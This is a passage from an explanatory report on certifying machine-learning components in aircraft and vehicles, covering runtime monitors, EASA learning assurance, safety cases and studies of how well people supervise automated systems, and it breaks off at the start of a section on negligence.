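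The size comparison doesn't show that the approach saves memory. These networks store only which advisory is best, and a plain array with one byte per grid point would do the same job in about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the Safety Nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact lookup table would cut the larger system to about 20 MiB, so the approach may still save memory on the full problem. Their argument for certification is stronger, since a complete list of the network's errors replaces a statistical estimate.

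### Why a camera network is harder to enclose

A Safety Net can't be used for a camera because nobody can list every possible image. A Simplex monitor has to be given the positions of obstacles. The F-16 system gets them from a stored map of the ground, and a collision-avoidance system receives the other aircraft's position by radio. The car's formula needs the distance $d$, and if a camera network supplies it, the monitor depends on the component it is supposed to check. When the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor applies its formula correctly to a road that appears clear and lets the car accelerate.

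Checking that the network's output is plausible does little to catch missed pedestrians, because an empty road is also plausible. The car can always brake, but it must first determine that it should, and there is no simple verified pedestrian detector to fall back on.

The usual solution is to add a second kind of sensor. Radar with conventional processing can detect something solid ahead without recognising what it is. The safety argument then depends, as in the arithmetic above, on how often the camera network and the radar miss the same object. Both could plausibly miss a pedestrian, who reflects radar much more weakly than a car does.

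### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to detect inputs unlike the training data. A typical monitor records how the network's internal units respond to its training examples and raises an alarm when a new input produces a very different pattern. It can detect a camera covered in mud, or a night scene when all the training images were taken in daytime, without anyone having to define what a pedestrian is.

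A monitor for unfamiliar inputs does not directly detect errors. If a network errs on 2 per cent of ordinary images, the monitor will pass those images because they look normal. It may also raise an alarm over a change that does not affect the answer. Hobbs and colleagues fitted a statistical model to simulations to predict from the network's internal activity whether it would meet its requirements. On data from the satellite flight, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. The same model's score for unfamiliarity stayed low throughout, so an alarm based on that score alone would have given no warning. The evidence comes from one flight, and the simulations had covered the cause of the failure, the Sun's approach to the target.

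Some monitors use the network's own confidence. Grosvenor and colleagues object that a model can be confidently wrong about conditions it was not trained on, and that its confidence has the same blind spots as its answers. They cite evidence that such uncertainty estimates get worse when the data shift, which is when a monitor is most needed. In the earlier calculation, a monitor that reads the network's own layers probably has a large shared fraction, and I know of no good reason to put it as low as 1 per cent.

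False alarms also limit these monitors. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags one ordinary image in a thousand would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several flagged images in a row would remove many of them, but a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in every half-second of waiting.

### Cheaper proofs for the surrounding code

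Enclosure shifts the need for verification from the learned component to the monitor, the switch and the fallback. These are ordinary code, so formal proof is possible, but it has been too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that such proofs are slow and error-prone even for experts, and that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many of the steps but still needed a person to manage the project.

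Language models can speed this work up by turning a specification into code together with a proof. Engineers don't have to trust the model's reasoning, because a separate program accepts the proof only if every step is valid. If the same methods work on flight software, a verified monitor should become affordable for many more products. However, proving that a monitor applies its braking formula correctly doesn't establish whether $b$ is 8 or 2 on the road that day.

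When proofs are easy to produce, engineers can also leave the learned component on the ground. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses an AI model only during the design of a spacecraft's attitude controller. The model proposes settings for the controller and a mathematical certificate of its stability. An exact check rejects any design whose certificate fails, and the proof checker Lean confirms the reported designs. The spacecraft then flies with a conventional controller that has a proof of stability. This works for attitude control because engineers can write the controller as a short set of equations.

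## Assuring the data and the training process

A neural network that processes camera images is hard to prove correct and hard to enclose, so much of the case for it has to rest on evidence about how engineers made it. EASA calls this approach learning assurance, and Issue 02 of its Concept Paper (2024) defines it as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component has to meet its requirements, generalise (perform well on inputs that were not in its training data) and be robust (keep performing in poor conditions).

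Researchers argued in 2023 that a runway-sign classifier could be approved at assurance level C. Suppose a team is building a similar system, in which a camera looks ahead while the aircraft taxis and a network finds each sign and shows its text to the pilots. A misread sign could contribute to the aircraft entering a runway that another aircraft is using.

### Requirements and data

EASA draws its process as a W, two Vs side by side. The first V goes down from requirements to data to training, then up through checks of the trained model. The second goes down as developers put the model on the aircraft's computer, then up as they check it there. The conventional parts of the system follow the ordinary V at the same time.

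The team starts by defining the operating domain. EASA separates the conditions in which the whole system will work from those in which the network has to work, which can be narrower. Aircraft taxi in fog, for example, but the team may limit the network to visibility above 800 metres, as long as something else blanks the display below that. The team also lists conditions for the network that matter only to a camera, such as contrast and the blur that vibration causes. Some limits depend on others, so the team might accept rain by day and exclude it at night, when wet tarmac reflects the lights. Specialists in the aircraft system and in the network then review the list for gaps.

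This stage produces a reviewed set of requirements. The data requirements cover where each image comes from, how accurate its label must be, which conditions the images must represent, and how the team protects the images from corruption.

Other requirements arise only during development. Suppose the camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide across a 60-degree view, and the team shrinks them to 640 pixels to speed up training. A sign two metres wide and 100 metres away then covers about 12 pixels instead of 37, probably too few to read. The smaller images shorten the distance at which the system is useful, even though the aircraft's requirements did not specify an image size. EASA expects developers to pass such derived requirements to the people who assess safety, as DO-178C does. This process covers the choices developers make, but not any rules the network has formed in its weights.

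The team needs three separate sets of labelled images. It adjusts the weights on the training set, compares candidate networks on the validation set (an unrelated use of the word "validation"), and keeps the test set for the end. In video at 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so splitting frames at random puts near-copies of training images into the test set, and the network scores well by memorising them. Putting all the footage from each airport into the same set avoids this. EASA expects strict independence between the sets for more critical components, but may accept some overlap for the least critical.

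Covering the operating domain takes a lot of images. Six kinds of sign, five distance bands, four kinds of light, four of weather and three pavement surfaces make 1,440 combinations. Testing each with 30 images would take 43,200 images. By the rule of three, 30 images without a mistake show only that the network misreads fewer than about one in ten images of that kind.

Developers can fill gaps in the data with synthetic images or altered copies of real ones. EASA's examples of alterations include flipping an image, but not every alteration suits every task. If the team horizontally flips an image of a sign whose arrow points left and keeps the old label, the network learns to read a right arrow as a left one. The evidence from this stage is therefore a set of checks on the images and labels, plus a record that traces each image to its source.

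### Training and the check on the trained model

Before training, the team records its choice of network, training method and performance measures. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA wants developers to identify the training hardware and software, and to qualify them if they claim credit for the training process. The preferred approach is to rely on that environment as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed model that training produces. The records should let an auditor trace the model back through its training run to the raw data.

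The team then runs the trained network on the test set, adds noise and bad weather, and looks for small changes in the input that alter the answer. EASA also asks for a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the network could do on new images than on the ones already tried. For a network that the team has fixed before the test, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives one. If the network gets a share $\hat e$ of $n$ independent test images wrong, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its true error rate $e$ satisfies

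$$e \;\le\; \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is 1.2 percentage points. This holds only if the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet.

A useful bound is much harder to get from the training images, because the training procedure picked this network to fit them. If it could have picked any of $M$ networks, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(M/\delta)$. The small braking network has 353 numbers, and if the computer stores each in 32 bits, there are $2^{11{,}296}$ possible networks. The margin for its 50,000 recorded stops is then 28 percentage points. For a sign classifier with a million weights and 100,000 images, the margin is over 1,000 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Researchers have sharper methods, and EASA funded a project called MLEAP partly to find practical ones, but it still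 lists generalisation bounds among the objectives that are hard to meet.

### Implementation and the check on the aircraft's computer

A model trained with 32-bit weights may have to be converted to 8-bit weights to fit the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that developers have to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. DO-178C still applies to the code that runs the model. But the team also has to compare the converted model with the trained one after integration, because checking the software or the hardware alone cannot establish that the two match.

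The overall score is a weak way to compare the original and converted models because two models with the same score can make different errors. If both read 98 per cent of the test images correctly, the converted model could still misread 50 images that the original read correctly, and correctly read 50 that the original misread. The team should compare the answers image by image, then test the complete system against the requirements at the top of the W. The evidence covers only this model on this computer, so if the computer changes later, the team must analyse again which objectives to repeat. In service, the system records data so that engineers can notice drift and investigate accidents.

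### Why the process stops at level C

EASA will at first accept only learned components that contain nothing at assurance level A or B, because it has little operating experience with the guidance and does not yet have accepted ways of meeting some of the hardest objectives at those levels. For networks that learn from unlabelled data, it will accept only level D.

If an aircraft passes ten signs per flight hour and every misreading by the sign classifier causes the failure in question, level C corresponds to about one failure in 100,000 hours, or one misreading in a million signs. To support that, the team would need three million test images without a mistake. Level B would take 300 million images and level A 30 billion. The team therefore cannot support even level C with test images alone. Level C becomes plausible because most misreadings do no harm, since the pilots can look at the sign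 themselves and have a clearance from the tower.

The 2023 paper strengthened its case for level C by using two dissimilar networks, so that one might catch the other's mistakes. With ordinary software, developers can sometimes build two independent items to a lower level than the function they share. EASA does not allow this reduction inside a learned component, so adding the second network does not reduce the evidence needed for the first. EASA's restriction seems right to the extent that both networks learn from the same images and are affected by the same gaps in them.

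Enclosing the network may be the way to reach higher levels. According to Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend this for weakly assured components. A guard for the sign classifier could compare each reading with an airport map and the aircraft's satellite position. However, the network would then matter most where the map is out of date, and the guard could not check it there.

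### Levels that grade the human role

Assurance levels A to E grade the harm that a failure could do. EASA has a second scale, its AI levels, which grades how much is left for a person to do. The same sign-reading network could sit anywhere on it:

| AI level | Division of work | The sign network in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system adds to what the person perceives | It shows the sign's text |
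| 1B | The system helps the person to choose an action | It compares the sign with the cleared route and suggests a turn |
| 2A | The system acts on tasks agreed in advance, and the person oversees it | It steers along a route that the pilot has set |
| 2B | The system and the person work out the task together | It proposes a detour, and the two divide the work again as they go |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person monitors from a distance | It taxis while someone watches remotely |
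| 3B | The system decides and acts unsupervised | It taxis alone |

At AI level 1 the person makes every decision and carries out every action. At level 2 the system can act, but the person keeps full oversight and can override it. At level 3 the system has full authority. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a level 0 for automated analysis that has no link to a decision.

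A high AI level does not imply danger. Software that sets the cabin lighting without supervision would be at AI level 3B and probably at assurance level E, whereas a display at AI level 1A could be at assurance level C if pilots rely on it to stay off a runway.

The scale also affects who answers for an accident. EASA treats accountability at AI levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice, because the user keeps oversight and remains accountable, but it acknowledges that level 3 will need separate treatment. This approach depends heavily on the user's ability to oversee the system. According to the 2026 conference paper, placing a person in the loop is not enough, because that person also needs training, alerts, and a workable way to override the system and recover.

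### Where the rules stand

EASA has not yet turned this guidance into general rules. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains general specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics at AI levels 1 and 2. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period, but comments did not close until March 2026. EASA had yet to respond to them on 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final decision for 2027.

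The second part will adapt the general rules to particular fields of aviation. EASA planned to consult on it in the first quarter of 2026, but *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed no such proposal at the end of May, and in September AVweb still described it as a future step. Under the plan, the resulting rules would follow in 2027, and those for fields outside the AI Act's list, such as aerodromes, in 2028.

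The guidance is being extended to systems without a person in charge. On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds AI level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules), and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA can apply its guidance to individual projects before the rules are final by writing special conditions for each one.

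The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983, which uses a W-shaped process like EASA's, is also late. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first release in mid-2026, but Tan still described it as a draft in October, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the committee writing it, gives a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The delay matters most to EASA, which wants the standard in time to support its own rules.

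The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, settles the details project by project. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, such as starting with low-criticality uses and keeping to existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate, but no detailed certification rules. In one early case, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes with a small neural network at level D. The company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and the training data and process. The two agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in a document that applies to several types of equipment.

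### A careful process without a failure rate

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises how developers build a model over how well the deployed model works. The FAA wants requirements, with evidence for each, for the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its operating domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data.

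The team building the sign classifier could follow every step of the W-shaped process and keep perfect records, and still not know how often the network will misread signs at an airport not represented in its data. Even a clean audit of the labelling does not measure the network's error rate.

Defenders of learning assurance can reply that aviation accepts DO-178C, which does not yield a failure rate either. They can also point out that a test score depends on the process behind it. If the labellers misunderstood one kind of sign, the same mistake is in the training and test sets, and the network's wrong answers are scored as correct. Only a check on the labels would find the problem. The W-shaped process already includes tests on unseen data.

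The second point is good, because nobody could trust the error figures that the FAA wants without controls on the data. The comparison with DO-178C is weaker. Developers of ordinary software can usually trace a mistake to particular lines and correct them, but a network's developers can't remove its mistakes one at a time. The network goes into service with a measured error rate, which the safety assessment has to take into account. Learning assurance also lacks DO-178C's service record. The missing number hardly matters at level D, where a mistake adds a little to the pilots' workload, but it is a good reason to refuse approval at levels A and B.

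### Safety cases

A reviewer using a process standard has to work out why meeting its objectives should make the system safe, a gap that Holloway and Graydon found in DO-178C. A safety case states that reasoning explicitly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual form, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

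For the sign classifier, the top claim might be that misread signs will not cause the aircraft to enter a runway without clearance more than once in 100,000 flight hours. The argument would divide this into smaller claims about how often the network misreads a sign that marks a runway, how often the pilots then fail to notice, and how often the tower fails to intervene. The test results support only the first claim. Writing the argument down shows that the case also needs a figure for the pilots, which cannot come from work on the training data.

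The University of York's method, AMLAS (2021), produces a safety case for a learned component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The stages are much like those in EASA's W, but each AMLAS stage ends with an argument as well as records. The team that split its footage by airport would therefore also have to explain why its chosen airports represent the rest.

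UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is less prescriptive about the process. It lists what a safety case for a driverless vehicle has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for performance. Developers also have to track measurements in service that would show if the claims in the safety case are no longer true.

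ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published for road vehicles in 2024, combines the two approaches. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot see through glare. Most of a trained network's errors are of the second kind. Under ISO/PAS 8800, carmakers derive safety requirements for the network from the hazards of the vehicle, manage the data through its own life cycle, and assemble the results into an assurance argument. They must also justify their own choice of acceptable error rate.

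A safety case is unreliable if the people preparing it are unwilling to look for flaws in it. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. This is a reason for the independent assessment that UL 4600 requires, and for assigning someone to challenge the argument.

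Lee and colleagues identify further difficulties with generative AI. Traditional safety cases assume a well-specified system with known ways of failing, whereas developers discover many of a language model's abilities and faults only after training. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, and the model's supplier may update it without notice. A frozen sign classifier avoids most of these problems because its weights do not change and a person can check its answers by reading the sign. A cockpit assistant built on a supplier's language model would face them, and the supplier could replace the model described in the safety case without telling the developer.

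## How well people supervise automated systems

The safety case for the runway-sign classifier needs a figure for how often pilots fail to notice a misread sign. Developers need a similar figure whenever they rely on a supervising person to make up for missing evidence about a learned component, because that person is then a safety component with a failure rate, like a monitor or a backup sensor.

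A supervisor may stop paying attention before the system makes a mistake, which psychologists call vigilance loss. An attentive supervisor may still follow a wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence, which is called automation bias. A supervisor who recognises the mistake may regain control too late. These failures need different remedies. An alarm can rouse an inattentive driver, but it doesn't help a radiologist who is already studying the image and believes the system's incorrect label.

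### The work that automation leaves

Supervising a machine can be harder than doing the work oneself. The classic explanation is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which draws mainly on chemical plants and similar industries. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the controls and taking over when something goes wrong.

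Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly in a few steps, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of watching, the experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner. But when automation fails, something unusual is probably happening, so the operator needs more skill than average. Manual operators often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, and a supervisor who has to act at once has no time for that. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the first supervisors were relying on skills they had gained through manual work, which later generations would lack.

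Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. For example, a lane-keeping system might steer against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre until it reaches its limit, then return control of a swerving car to the driver.

Bainbridge called monitoring an "impossible task" when a computer has replaced people because it makes better decisions. The operator cannot check those decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Her paper is mostly argument, with few measurements. The argument probably applies more strongly to learned components, because the supervisor of an ordinary controller can at least look up the rule it should be following.

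### When errors are rare

Citing laboratory studies from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Drivers have more to look at, but a good driving system may go months without needing them to intervene. The fatal crashes at Tempe in 2018 and Key Largo in 2019 happened while a driver was supposed to be watching the road.

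Rare errors also reduce the catch rate of a person who stays fully alert. Suppose a checker takes part in a short trial in which half of a system's outputs are wrong, catches 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly challenges 10 per cent of the correct outputs. In the standard psychological model, each output gives the checker a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong, and the checker objects when the impression exceeds a threshold $t$. The impressions from correct outputs follow a bell curve, and those from errors follow the same curve shifted up by $d$ standard deviations. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$, then

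$$\text{errors caught} = \Phi(d-t), \qquad \text{correct outputs challenged} = \Phi(-t)$$

The trial results give a threshold of $t = 1.28$ and an ability to tell right from wrong outputs of $d = 2.56$. In service, one output in 1,000 is wrong, so a checker who kept the same threshold would raise about 111 false objections for every error caught. Few people would keep objecting that often, and few employers would allow it. The checker therefore objects less readily, while $d$ stays the same.

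| Correct outputs challenged | Errors caught | False objections per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 111 |
| 1% | 59% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 3 |

If a component fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, a supervisor who catches 90 per cent of failures reduces the rate to one in 100,000 hours, about the limit for level C. A supervisor who catches 30 per cent reduces it only to one in 14,000 hours. If that supervisor is also inattentive half the time, the share caught falls to 15 per cent.

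Breast screening shows a similar pattern. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested readers on a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. They found a markedly larger share of the cancers than the original screening, in which cancers were rare, but also raised markedly more false alarms. Other differences between the two settings may have contributed.

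Measuring the share of errors that a supervisor catches in service is as hard as measuring it for a runtime monitor, because real errors take so long to collect. Most experiments therefore make errors more common than they are in service.

### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced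 ones 46 per cent.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than real systems make, and that no patient depended on the readings. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the result, because frequent errors give readers more reason to be suspicious than they would have in practice, while having no patient gives them less reason to be careful.

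People can also miss a problem because the system doesn't flag it. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but this is the most worrying kind of result for the supervisor's failure rate, because using the system made the readers worse at catching its misses.

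Experience does not protect people consistently. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI gave false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. Very experienced readers gave that rating as often as before. In the mammography experiment, however, even the very experienced readers did much worse. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

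Language models can have the same effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. That half scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those with unaltered advice. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

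### Taking back control

Drivers face a time limit that radiologists usually do not. A Level 2 driving system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system lets the driver do something else until it signals the driver to take over. Takeover time is the time from that signal, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

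Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, almost all in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 80 metres. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same studies show what makes a difference:

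| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Alert by sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert only | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for types of alert come from five or fewer studies each.

Some drivers take much longer than most to resume control from an automated vehicle, so a system that allows only the average time gives many people too little. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Those who had been reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover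 time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The slowest drivers may not have hurried because they were under no time pressure, so 25.7 seconds does not show how long they would need in an emergency.

Giving every driver a very long warning does not solve the problem either. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that outcomes improve as the time allowed rises above what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm.

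*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. The cars asked the driver to take over about half a second before leaving the lane. A driver who waited for the request would have had almost no chance of staying in the lane, so the driver would have to see the problem before the car gave a warning.

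Drivers on real roads often act before the automated system disengages. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and analysed 6,206 that happened during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In 66 per cent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged. But in 2,031 cases the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision (how long until the cars would touch at their current speeds) was lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before.

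This means that the danger often peaks after the driver has taken over. The drivers did not necessarily react badly, since any car keeps closing the gap until its brakes have slowed it enough. The data include only drivers who intervened, so they don't measure how often drivers failed to intervene when they should have.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Adding a supervisor makes sense if the pair does better than the system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in performance as $g$, the gap between average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the pairs did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.23$).

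When people outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). In one group of experiments with the same design, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

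If that is right, supervision becomes less useful as systems improve, even though better systems are easier to get approved. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models, and they measured average performance. A supervisor who slightly lowers average performance might still be worth having if the few errors they catch would otherwise be fatal, but few experiments test this.

Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent on complex written cases with GPT-4's help and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

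Breast screening has produced much better results. Sweden's MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so readers working with AI were not missing more of them. The trial is good evidence that AI helps radiologists, but because it had no group in which the AI read alone, it doesn't show how often they corrected its mistakes.

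Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may explain the difference. A radiologist can look at a spot the AI marks on a mammogram, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, pilots should be relatively good at supervising the runway-sign display, because they can check it at a glance.

### Loss of skill

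Doctors have begun to test Bainbridge's prediction about fading skills in colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible polyps on the video. A Polish study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Sánchez notes that the two groups of patients may have differed and that other things may also have changed.

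Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
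| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The Norwegian study deserves more weight because it was prospective and followed the same doctors through all three phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are probably the easiest to overlook. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who had trained with AI did better later without it, though the study included only six doctors.

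These doctors kept doing colonoscopies by hand throughout, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with operators who stop doing the work. The colonoscopy studies therefore provide little evidence about a driver or pilot who lets the system handle nearly everything for years.

### Remedies

Driver monitoring uses a camera or a steering-wheel sensor to detect when a driver looks away or lets go, and then warns the driver. The takeover studies give a rough idea of the possible gain. Drivers without a phone in their hands take over about 1.3 seconds sooner on average, and a car going 30 metres per second travels about 40 metres in that time. But a camera can only detect where the driver is looking, not whether the driver is paying attention. Bainbridge made a similar objection to the older practice of making operators log instrument readings, because people can write down numbers without noticing what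 they are. She also warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting the system.

Practice speeds up takeovers, at least within an experiment, where the second attempt was one second faster than the first. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical.

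General teaching about AI seems weaker. The Pakistani physicians who lost 14 points to wrong advice had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger loss. Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

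Another idea is to hide the AI's answer until the person has made their own judgment. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. This before-and-after comparison cannot show whether judging first worked better than seeing the AI's answer immediately. Judging first also doesn't stop people from deferring to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms first and then saw the AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

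According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has proposed showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for the first two is discouraging, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference on average.

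A more specific warning worked better in a 2026 trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is about half the 14 points by which wrong advice lowered scores in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models.

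Three other language models rated the advice to produce the traffic light, so part of the checking had moved from the person to software. This remedy works only to the extent that those models make different mistakes from the one they are rating. Runtime monitors have the same independence problem. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and other models may find planted errors easier to spot than natural ones.

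For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wrote that the response must be automatic and reliable, however expensive, rather than left to a better supervisor. If this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

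## The legal rules that divide responsibility

When a supervisor misses a system's error and someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide who pays. The injured person can usually claim from anyone whose carelessness contributed to the accident, and from the maker of a defective product, often without having to prove that the maker was careless. Contracts and insurance can then move the cost to someone else.

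Suppose a driverless truck moves trailers around a freight yard at night. A camera network looks for people, and a contractor in a control room watches the video and can stop the truck. One night the network misses a visitor in dark clothes while the contractor is looking at a phone, and the truck causes injuries that cost the visitor $1 million. The developer had trained the network on few night images. The freight company, the deployer, had assigned the contractor six trucks to watch, although the manual recommends two.

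### Negligence

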